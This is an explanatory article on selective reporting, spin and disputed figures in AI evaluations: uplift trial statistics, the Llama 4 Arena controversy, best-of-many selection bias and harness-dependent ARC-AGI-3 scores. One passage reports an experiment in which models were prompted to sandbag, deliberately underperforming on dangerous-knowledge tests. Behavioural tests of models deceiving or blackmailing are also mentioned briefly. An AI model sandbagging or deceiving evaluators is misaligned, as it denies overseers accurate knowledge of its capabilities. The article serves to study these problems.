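# Selective reporting and disputed effect estimates in AI capability and safety evaluations

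## How a test result becomes a headline figure

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or what harm it might do or help someone do. AI companies, universities, independent research groups and government institutes all run evaluations. Most evaluations produce a number, such as the percentage of questions a model got right or the difference in success between people with and without AI help. Announcements, news reports and critics then repeat one such number, the headline figure, often without describing the test conditions.

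Two parties can summarize the same evaluation in opposite ways without either stating a false number. Such disputes have arisen over benchmark scores, whether AI speeds up programmers, AI help with dangerous biology, how often models resort to blackmail in tests, and how far Chinese models trail American ones. They depend on a few statistical ideas and on choices people made between the raw data and the press report.

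### Benchmarks, behavioural tests and uplift trials

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), for example, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Benchmarks are often neither documented nor repeated, although they are cheap to run and look easy to repeat. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical publications, cites an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts for replicating the results. A model can also score highly by recalling answers from its training data. In 2023 two researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, easy problems from a coding-competition site. It regularly solved those added before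 5 September 2021 and none of the later ones, which suggests that it had seen the older problems in training.

In a behavioural test, researchers run a model through the same staged situation many times and report the share of runs in which it misbehaves, for instance by deceiving the person it works for. Because there is no answer key, a person or another AI model has to read each transcript and decide whether the model misbehaved. The resulting rate applies only to that situation, so a rate of 30% in one invented office does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

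An uplift trial measures how people perform with and without an AI system. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to one of the two groups, give everyone the same task, and compare the results. Because assignment is random, the groups initially differ only by chance and in their access to the AI. The comparison produces an effect estimate, which is the study's best figure for how much the AI changed the outcome, along with its uncertainty. Drug trials use the same design, and most of the terms used to debate the results come from medicine.

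### One trial, three correct descriptions

In a hypothetical trial, 200 people attempt a difficult planning task, 100 with an AI system and 100 without. Twelve succeed with AI and eight without it.

The same trial can support three correct statements: AI made people 50% more likely to succeed, AI raised the success rate by 4 percentage points, and the trial found no significant difference. Someone who wants to raise the alarm can report the first, while someone who wants to calm things down can report either of the others.

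The "50%" comes from the ratio of the two success rates, 12% divided by 8%, which is 1.5. The "4 points" is the difference between them. A ratio leaves out the starting level, so 60 successes against 40 in every hundred also gives 1.5, as does 3 against 2 in every ten thousand. Estimating how many extra successes to expect among 1,000 similar people requires the difference, which implies 40. The ratio may carry over better to people who start from a different success rate than the volunteers did. The same result can also be reported as AI having "cut failures by 4%", because the failure rate was 88% with AI and 92% without.

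Both figures are uncertain, because another 200 volunteers would have produced slightly different counts. For the difference, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 100) ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 points.

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to +12 points. The same calculation for the ratio, on a logarithmic scale, gives about 0.6 to 3.5. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that, if the study's assumptions hold, effect sizes inside such an interval are more compatible with the data than those outside it. The 95% is how often intervals computed this way would contain the true effect across many valid studies. It is not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

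"No significant difference" refers to the P value, which is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if AI had no effect and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is 0.05 or less, which corresponds to a 95% interval that excludes "no effect" (zero for a difference, 1 for a ratio). In the invented trial, P is about 0.35, far above that threshold.

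The trial was too small to show whether AI made a difference. The interval runs from AI somewhat lowering the success rate to AI more than tripling it. If the true effect were exactly 4 points, a trial of this size would have about a one-in-six chance of reaching significance, and an 80% chance would require roughly 880 people in each group.

Medical researchers have for decades mistaken a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients although its sample size calculation had called for 1,800. The investigators declared the treatments equally effective, even though the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks.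 Only five were statistically significant, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment because most of the individual trials had looked negative. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, estimates that around half of research papers still wrongly report a nonsignificant result as "no effect". Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals, including statisticians, and found misreadings in every group. Giving people an effect estimate with its confidence interval instead of a P value reduced some of the errors, but many remained.

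To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need a different test, the equivalence test that Halsey explains. They fix in advance the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 points, and then check whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly between −5 and +5. In the invented trial the interval runs from −3 to +11, so the test fails. With 2,000 people per group and 164 successes against 160, it would run from about −1.2 to +1.6, and the researchers could fairly report that any effect is smaller than 5 points. The choice of 5 points is open to argument, and many people would want a much lower threshold for help with a weapon.

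The burden of proof also depends on the subject. Altman and Bland think it is usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it. For a possible public hazard, they question whether a lack of evidence justifies doing nothing, and they advise looking at the size of the possible effect and the width of the confidence interval. A trial of dangerous AI assistance concerns a possible public hazard, so the same advice applies.

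### The choices on the way to the press

The choice of task, made before any data are collected, limits the effect a trial can find. If 95 people in 100 can do the task unaided, AI can raise the success rate by at most five percentage points, and if nobody can do it even with AI, the trial will find no effect.

Next the researchers decide which runs or participants to count. Suppose that 20 people in the invented AI group never opened the AI system, and that none of them succeeded. Excluding them changes the result from 12 of 100 to 12 of 80, or 15%, and the headline becomes "nearly twice as likely". But the comparison loses the benefit of random assignment, because people who ignore a tool may also put in little effort, and the researchers can't remove similar people from the other group. The same question arises in tests of models when runs crash or the model refuses to take part.

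The result also depends on which outcome is reported. A trial can record whether people finished, how long they took and how experts graded the work, and each of these can be defined in several ways. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one medical trial that applied eight definitions of "bleeding" to the same data. The odds ratio (the odds of the event in one group divided by the odds in the other, with 1 meaning no difference) ranged from 0.23, which suggests a large effect, to 0.94, which suggests almost none. The P value ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89.

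Testing more outcomes also makes a false positive more likely, a problem statisticians call multiple comparisons. If AI has no effect and researchers test five independent outcomes at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With twenty outcomes, it is 64%. A common remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so that each of five outcomes must reach 0.01. In a 2016 statement quoted by the legal blog Schachtman Law, the American Statistical Association asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every analysis they ran, since a P value means little without that information.

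Correcting for multiple tests can also change the headline result. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), an essay by the model-evaluation researcher Lawrence Chan, criticises OpenAI's trial of whether GPT-4 helped students and experts with five stages of planning a biological weapon. By Chan's account, experts did better with GPT-4 on all five stages and students on three, and adding the stages together gave a significant effect. OpenAI tested the five stages separately, applied a stricter significance threshold and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages are parts of a single task. His objection has some merit, because dividing the threshold by the number of tests is too strict when outcomes tend to be correlated. However, a critic who adds up the stages has also chosen an analysis after seeing the results.

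A score needs a comparison, and the choice of comparison can matter as much as the score. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024, it reported an MMLU score of 88.7%, against 86.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o had worked through the questions step by step, while the other models in the comparison had not. OpenAI mentioned this in a caption. Chan notes that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the method used for the other models, which reduces its lead from 1.9 points to 0.4. A few months earlier, Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with the scores of the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan found results for both. Chan does not accuse either company of deliberate deception, since the performance of a rival's frequently updated model is hard to determine.

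After a result is analysed, scientists, press officers and journalists each put it into words. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, followed 70 medical trials from journal article to press release, and 41 of them on to the news. They found wording that overstated the treatment's benefit in 26 of the 28 press releases (93%) whose article already overstated it in the abstract's conclusions, but in only 7 of the other 42 (17%). So the exaggeration mostly began with the scientists, and press officers and journalists passed it on. Two readers agreed only moderately on what counted as exaggeration, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is too wide for their disagreement to explain.

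Finally, someone decides whether to publish the result. Prieto and colleagues cite estimates that the odds of full reporting are 2.2 to 4.7 times higher for significant outcomes than for nonsignificant ones. A company that tests its own model in private can withhold a result even more easily, because outsiders may never learn that it ran the test.

### Selective reporting, spin, fraud and disagreement

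Selective reporting means choosing what to publish based on the results. *Rethinking the assessment of risk of bias due to selective reporting* distinguishes between omitting an outcome that the researchers measured and publishing only the most favourable of several analyses of an outcome. In both cases each published number may be accurate, but P values and confidence intervals lose their usual meaning because they assume that nobody picked the analysis for its result. Greenland and colleagues point out that people may select a P value for being large as well as for being small. Selection for large P values gets little attention in medicine, where a company normally hopes to find an effect, but it matters a good deal in AI safety, where a developer may hope to find none.

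Selective reporting is hard for outsiders to prove. Prieto and colleagues report that a third of a sample of 389 medical trials had changed the primary endpoint, the outcome named in advance as a trial's main test, and that these trials reported larger effects. They also warn that a change does not prove bias, since researchers can have good scientific reasons for it. Outsiders can check for such changes in medicine only because researchers publicly record the plans for many trials beforehand, a practice known as pre-registration.

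Spin concerns wording and emphasis. The standard definition comes from *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2010), which describes spin as reporting strategies, "whatever their motive", that present a treatment as beneficial although the primary outcome showed no significant difference, or that distract the reader from that result. Of the 72 trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes it examined, 42 (58%) had spin in the abstract's conclusions. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, a recent check of 71 trials in myeloma, a blood cancer, found spin in 25, mostly hopeful language such as "encouraging" for a nonsignificant finding. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment in which Boutron and colleagues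 gave 300 clinicians abstracts of cancer trials with nonsignificant results, half with spin and half without. Those who read the versions with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial.

For AI, the definition of spin has to cover both overstating and understating an effect. In the invented trial, reporting that "AI makes an attacker 50% more likely to succeed" without mentioning the interval is spin. Reporting that "the trial shows that AI gives attackers no help" goes beyond spin, because it is false.

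Fraud means inventing data, altering them, or knowingly misstating what they are. Chan thinks outright fraud is rare among AI companies and that their specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct. Spin and selective reporting can occur without dishonesty, and Boutron and colleagues include ignorance and unconscious bias as possible causes alongside intent to deceive. Analysts can also disagree honestly about method. Two competent analysts may prefer different outcomes or corrections for reasons they would have given before seeing any data, and if both publish everything they ran, readers can judge for themselves. The argument over OpenAI's five stages can be read this way. Honest disagreement differs from selective reporting in that the result doesn't influence the choice of analysis, but a finished report rarely contains enough information to tell whether it did.

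### Who gains from which number

Developers gain from high scores on tests of ability. Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as part of corporate marketing, used to attract customers and investors. On tests of danger, developers usually gain from low scores, which make it easier to release a model and avoid regulation. The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, so a score can lead to legal duties. Eriksson and colleagues use the term "sandbagging" for deliberate underperformance, and they cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while scoring normally on harmless ones. An alarming result can also help a developer, by making its product look powerful and the company look candid for reporting it.

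Critics who warn of catastrophe gain attention and support for strict rules from high figures for ability and danger, while critics who think the industry oversells its products benefit from low figures for ability. A government can use a high danger figure to justify new laws or a larger budget for its testing institute, or a low one to justify leaving companies alone. Officials may also find either a wide or a narrow lead over a foreign rival useful, because the first suggests that their policy is working and the second that they should spend more.

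Someone's interest in a result is a reason to check their choices, but weak evidence that they distorted anything. Yavchitz and colleagues found spin in 45% of press releases about trials with commercial funding and in 49% of the others. But 70 press releases are too few to rule out that commercial funding increases spin, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 27 percentage points less spin with commercial funding to 20 points more.

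## Choosing which scores to publish, and Llama 4

A developer that tests several versions of a model, or one model on several benchmarks, has to decide which scores to publish. If it publishes only the best ones, they can make the model look stronger than it is, even if each score is accurate. The best-known dispute of this kind is about how Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, placed on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking.

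### How the Chatbot Arena ranks models

The Arena began at UC Berkeley in 2023, and its operators now call themselves LMArena. A visitor to the site types in any question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that statisticians also apply to sports and online games. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

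P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

LMArena calculates the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points on a scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes that aren't ties, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%, so voters can barely distinguish adjacent models on the leaderboard.

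The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly by using the opponents they share. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of the Arena, describes the conditions this requires. The votes must be an unbiased sample of each model's performance, the mix of question types must stay roughly the same over time, and a chain of shared opponents must connect every model to every other.

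### The version Meta submitted

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download. Its announcement gave Maverick an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that this was slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the score came from a version Meta had not released, which the announcement called "an experimental chat version".

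Users soon noticed that the Maverick they could download behaved quite differently from the one in the Arena. The newsletter Interconnects found the explanation in Meta's announcement. Its post *Llama 4* called the wording "sneaky" and objected that Meta had not released the model behind its flagship result. Meta had disclosed the difference, but only in a few words within a sentence praising Maverick's performance for its cost. Most readers would have assumed the score belonged to the downloadable model.

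LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The model fell from second place to fifth under style control, an optional leaderboard setting that tries to remove the influence of length and formatting on votes. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. It also said Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy did not match what LMArena expected of developers.

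LMArena changed its rules and tested the released Maverick, as Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* reported. On 12 April that model ranked 32nd. The drop of thirty places may overstate the difference in quality. The Decoder pointed out that score differences between models are often marginal, and that Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below the older Qwen 2.5. The result is strong evidence that second place did not apply to the model people could download, though it is weak evidence of how good that model was.

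An anonymous post, reproduced in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, made a different accusation, that company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test questions into Llama 4's training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said this was "simply not true" and blamed the uneven quality users saw on services that were still setting up the models. He did not deny that Meta had entered a special version in the Arena, which the company had already acknowledged. ITPro's headline, *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*, made his denial sound much broader than it was.

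In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results" (quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*). This goes further than the Arena episode, since it implies that Meta also switched versions between other tests. LeCun was senior at Meta, but he may not have seen the work himself. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had recently described himself as having had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving after disagreements over the company's direction. Fortune (2026) also reported that Meta had later admitted to using unreleased versions, tuned for specific tasks, to raise its scores. The article was about Meta's next big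 model, Muse Spark, and treated that model's published results as provisional until independent experts had checked them.

### The best of 27

At the end of April 2025, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of about two million Arena votes. It made the more general accusation that some companies were testing several unnamed versions of a model in the Arena before release and then publishing the score of only one. In about 5,800 comparisons they collected from the site between January and March, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta versions on the Arena's separate ranking for image tasks brought the company's total to 43. LMArena's detailed reply did not dispute these counts. The abstract of the later conference version still gives the figure of 27 but attributes it only to "one provider".

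Testing many versions and publishing the best score inflates that score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus some luck in the voting, and the highest of several measured scores usually belongs to a version that was lucky. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best score is expected to exceed the true one by

- 0.56 standard errors with 2 versions,
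- 1.54 with 10,
- 2.0 with 27,
- 2.25 with 50.

For evenly matched models, a score based on n votes has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points. That is about 8 points after 2,000 votes, the number LMArena then required before it listed a model it had tested in advance. The best of 27 identical versions would therefore score about 16 points too high on average. A single version would score that much too high by chance only about one time in 40. This is the same multiple-comparisons problem that arises when a trial measures many outcomes.

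The two sides disagreed about the size of the effect. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for only 10 versions, which would require a much wider spread of scores. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that these figures depended on a spread the researchers had chosen themselves and were unrelated to actual Arena data. LMArena estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible for versions that differ only by luck.

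Picking the best of 20 versions gains 50 points only if their measured scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, several times the error from voting alone. Real versions can differ that much. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, and they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. But when versions truly differ, most of the winner's lead is real. If the true scores of 27 versions had a standard deviation of 25 points and voting added an error of 8, the best measured score would be a little over 50 points above the average, and only about 5 of those points would be luck.

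LMArena makes a similar argument, that any sizeable gain must come from a better model and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This argument is fair when the developer releases the winning version, but Meta did not. It also assumes that Arena voters prefer the more useful answer, and the experimental Maverick's long, emoticon-filled answers give some reason to doubt this.

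Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a smaller model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. But a developer allowed to keep the higher of two scores benefits from that noise, gaining about 6 points on average when the copies are measured this imprecisely.

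LMArena's best defence is that voting continues after a model's release. The new votes play no part in choosing which version to release, so they dilute the selection bias. A 16-point bias after 2,000 votes falls to about 8 points after 2,000 more, and to less than 2 points once the total reaches 20,000. But announcements and news reports appear at launch, when the bias is largest. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 votes after release. A developer that tests exactly 10 would avoid the label and could still expect a boost of about 12 points.

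In its first response, LMArena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison thought this didn't answer the criticism, because the company can decide which version to release after seeing the scores. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), he asked for a footnote to each top score giving the number of versions tested and the scores of those the company dropped. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing to, for example, three versions at a time.

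It is unknown how much selection contributed to Maverick's score of 1417. Singh and colleagues did not have access to the scores of Meta's private versions, and deliberate tuning for the Arena could explain much of the result without any luck.

### Who gets to test, and who gets the data

Several of the authors work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete in the Arena, and they say the study grew out of their experience of submitting models there. They believed that LMArena had told only a few favoured companies about private testing. They found no private versions from academic laboratories and only one from the start-up Reka. LMArena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine models before release in 2025, two to three times as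 many as for OpenAI or xAI. Large companies also develop more models, so unequal numbers don't prove unequal treatment. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple versions, which suggests that the earlier policy had not been fully clear. It also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, although the experimental Maverick had held second place a few weeks before.

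A company whose models appear more often also collects more questions and votes, which it can use to train later models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The paper gives 8.9% for models it classes as fully open-source, or 38.6% with open-weight models included.

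Some models also appeared far more often than others. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while Reka's maximum was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a sensible reason for a website, but Singh and colleagues preferred an earlier proposal by the Arena's organisers to show the models with the most uncertain scores most often.

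"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that LMArena had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. It had stopped showing 80% of proprietary models and 88 to 89% of the others. A retired model's score can go out of date because the questions change. For example, the share of Russian questions rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and a gradual shift from one kind of task to another, removing one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

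To test whether training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the Arena. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, and the one whose training data were 70% from the Arena won 49.9%. The paper's abstract gives the relative increase, "up to 112%"; the absolute increase is about 26 percentage points. On MMLU's academic questions, the same two copies scored 66.5% and 65.9%, so the Arena data evidently improved the model's answers to Arena questions without making it more knowledgeable.

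LMArena objected that an AI model, not human voters, had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment could not show a 112% gain in the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had noted that ArenaHard's model rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But a high correlation across existing models does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would do as well with human voters as it did with the AI judge. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data gives an advantage, but the size of that advantage in the Arena is uncertain.

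### Which benchmarks make it into an announcement

Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks in 112 of the announcements, while the other 27 mentioned none. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common benchmark, based on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the releases they analysed, and the fifteenth most common in only 16%. A customer comparing two new models from their announcements will often find few benchmarks in common.

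Developers describe the same test differently. LiveCodeBench's creators say it measures programming ability, but only 53.7% of the announcements that included it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or, in one case, "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Doubts about a benchmark's quality also did little to discourage developers from using it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. More than 60% of the references to that benchmark in Baack and colleagues' data came after the report.

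Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress that suits their market position. Their data show that announcements are hard to compare, but they can't show that developers left out bad results, because nobody outside a company knows what else it ran. Fragmentation also has innocent causes. A model that generates video needs different tests from one that writes code, and 28.1% of the benchmarks weren't published until 2025. The study also excluded model cards, the longer technical documents that often accompany a release, so a benchmark missing from an announcement may still have a published score.

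### Accurate scores, chosen selectively

The individual scores that developers publish seem to be mostly accurate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and compared the results with the published scores. None of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5's published score was 85.7%, and it got 84.5% in Epoch's test. For Llama 4 Maverick, whose release became notorious for its Arena score, the figures were 69.8% and 67%.

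The check could have missed a moderate exaggeration. Epoch's standard error for Maverick was 2.8 points, so Meta's figure would have had to be about 5.5 points too high for the difference to be significant. Most of that error reflects how much the score might change with a different set of questions, but Epoch and Meta used the same set, so the test was even less likely to detect an exaggeration. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, but by at most 2.8 points. Running the same questions again also can't show whether a model saw them during training, since its score would be inflated both times, so Epoch's result doesn't settle the rumour that Al-Dahle denied.

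Epoch also examined only one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, which was the most popular among Western developers in Baack and colleagues' data, so many people would notice an inflated score. The roughly 100 benchmarks that only one developer mentions get much less scrutiny.

Even if every published score is exact, the choice of benchmarks can mislead. Suppose two companies have equally good models and test both on the same 24 benchmarks. The differences between the two models' scores average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If each company publishes only the eight benchmarks where its own model compares best with its rival's, each can claim an average lead of about 3 points. An independent laboratory that repeated the published tests would confirm both claims.

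Epoch's own comparison has a gap of this kind because Mistral had not published a GPQA score for Mistral Large. Epoch instead used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed. That score, 48.6%, was the lowest of the eight. Mistral may have had an ordinary reason for not publishing a score, and the one it endorsed was slightly below the 51.3% that Epoch measured.

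## Choosing how a test is run and scored

After choosing a model and a benchmark, testers must also decide what software surrounds the model, which runs to include, and what counts as success. In 2026, such decisions changed one OpenAI model's score from 63% to almost 100%, and another's result from about 11 hours to more than 270.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player must explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and carry out a plan. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation built it to measure how far AI remains from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, rather than counting the share of games won. People can solve every game, but OpenAI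 estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that sends a model the task during a test, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember.

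These two harnesses differ in what they retain from earlier moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the problem in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol writes private reasoning before each move. ARC Prize's harness deleted that reasoning after every move, leaving Sol with its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also cut off the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

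The Provider Adapter harness gives Astra both features. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize ran each version at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
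| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The harness mattered more than the effort setting. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than in its best Standard run. That setting should leave little reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain there presumably came from how the adapter handles the record of past moves.

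Each headline figure is the best of six. ARC Prize runs each setting once and does not average, so the 1.3-point difference between 99.9% and the adapter's score at maximum effort could be due to chance. Its testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but the Astra runs cost about $26,000 to $50,000 with the Standard harness and $17,000 to $23,000 with the adapter. Applying the cap strictly might have lowered the scores with both harnesses.

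### The model or the product

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the higher figure, describing Astra as "saturating" the benchmark at 99.9%, meaning that almost no room for improvement is left. According to a footnote, OpenAI's harness changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". ARC Prize gave the 62.7% figure first, followed by 99.9% in the same sentence. It called Astra a step change in ability but said it was not claiming that the model is AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at a news conference, saying that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

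ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. It based its original caution about harnesses on tests with Duke University, which The Decoder described. With a hand-made harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the high score evidently owed much to the person who wrote the harness.

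OpenAI's two settings are different. The company trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests a setup its customers don't use. Human players also remember what they were thinking one move earlier, which weakens the Standard harness as a comparison with people. The disagreement is about whether a model's ability to manage its own memory is part of the intelligence being tested or a job for the surrounding software.

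ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet had largely accepted OpenAI's case in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. Live Science describes the adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* counters that any developer can use the features behind it. Developers can turn them on, but only for OpenAI's models.

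The 99.9% is therefore a reasonable figure for OpenAI's product on games of this kind. But OpenAI's results table put it beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both of which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about twice Opus 5's score and eight times Sol's.

Other harnesses have also produced near-perfect scores. Strands Agents says Opus 5 reached 99.95% with its open-source harness, and TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with one from Nvidia. The Strands result is the vendor's own claim, and either harness may give more help than OpenAI's adapter. But if both results are accurate, a score near 100% with a helpful harness does little to distinguish Astra from a model that scored half as much under standard conditions.

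The Decoder's July article had a similar problem. It compared Sol's 38.3%, obtained with OpenAI's settings, with Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's score came from the public games, while ARC Prize's official scores come from a semi-private set. With the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private set, so the two sets are not interchangeable.

Press reports of the Astra result differed in which figure they emphasized. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, put the lower score in the headline. Willison led with 99.9% but gave both figures and their costs. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* discussed how much harnesses matter but repeated the 99.9% figure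 without naming the harness used.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A harness affects a test's result by changing what the model does, and the rules for scoring the model's finished work can change the result just as much. The clearest example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and expresses their ability as a time horizon.

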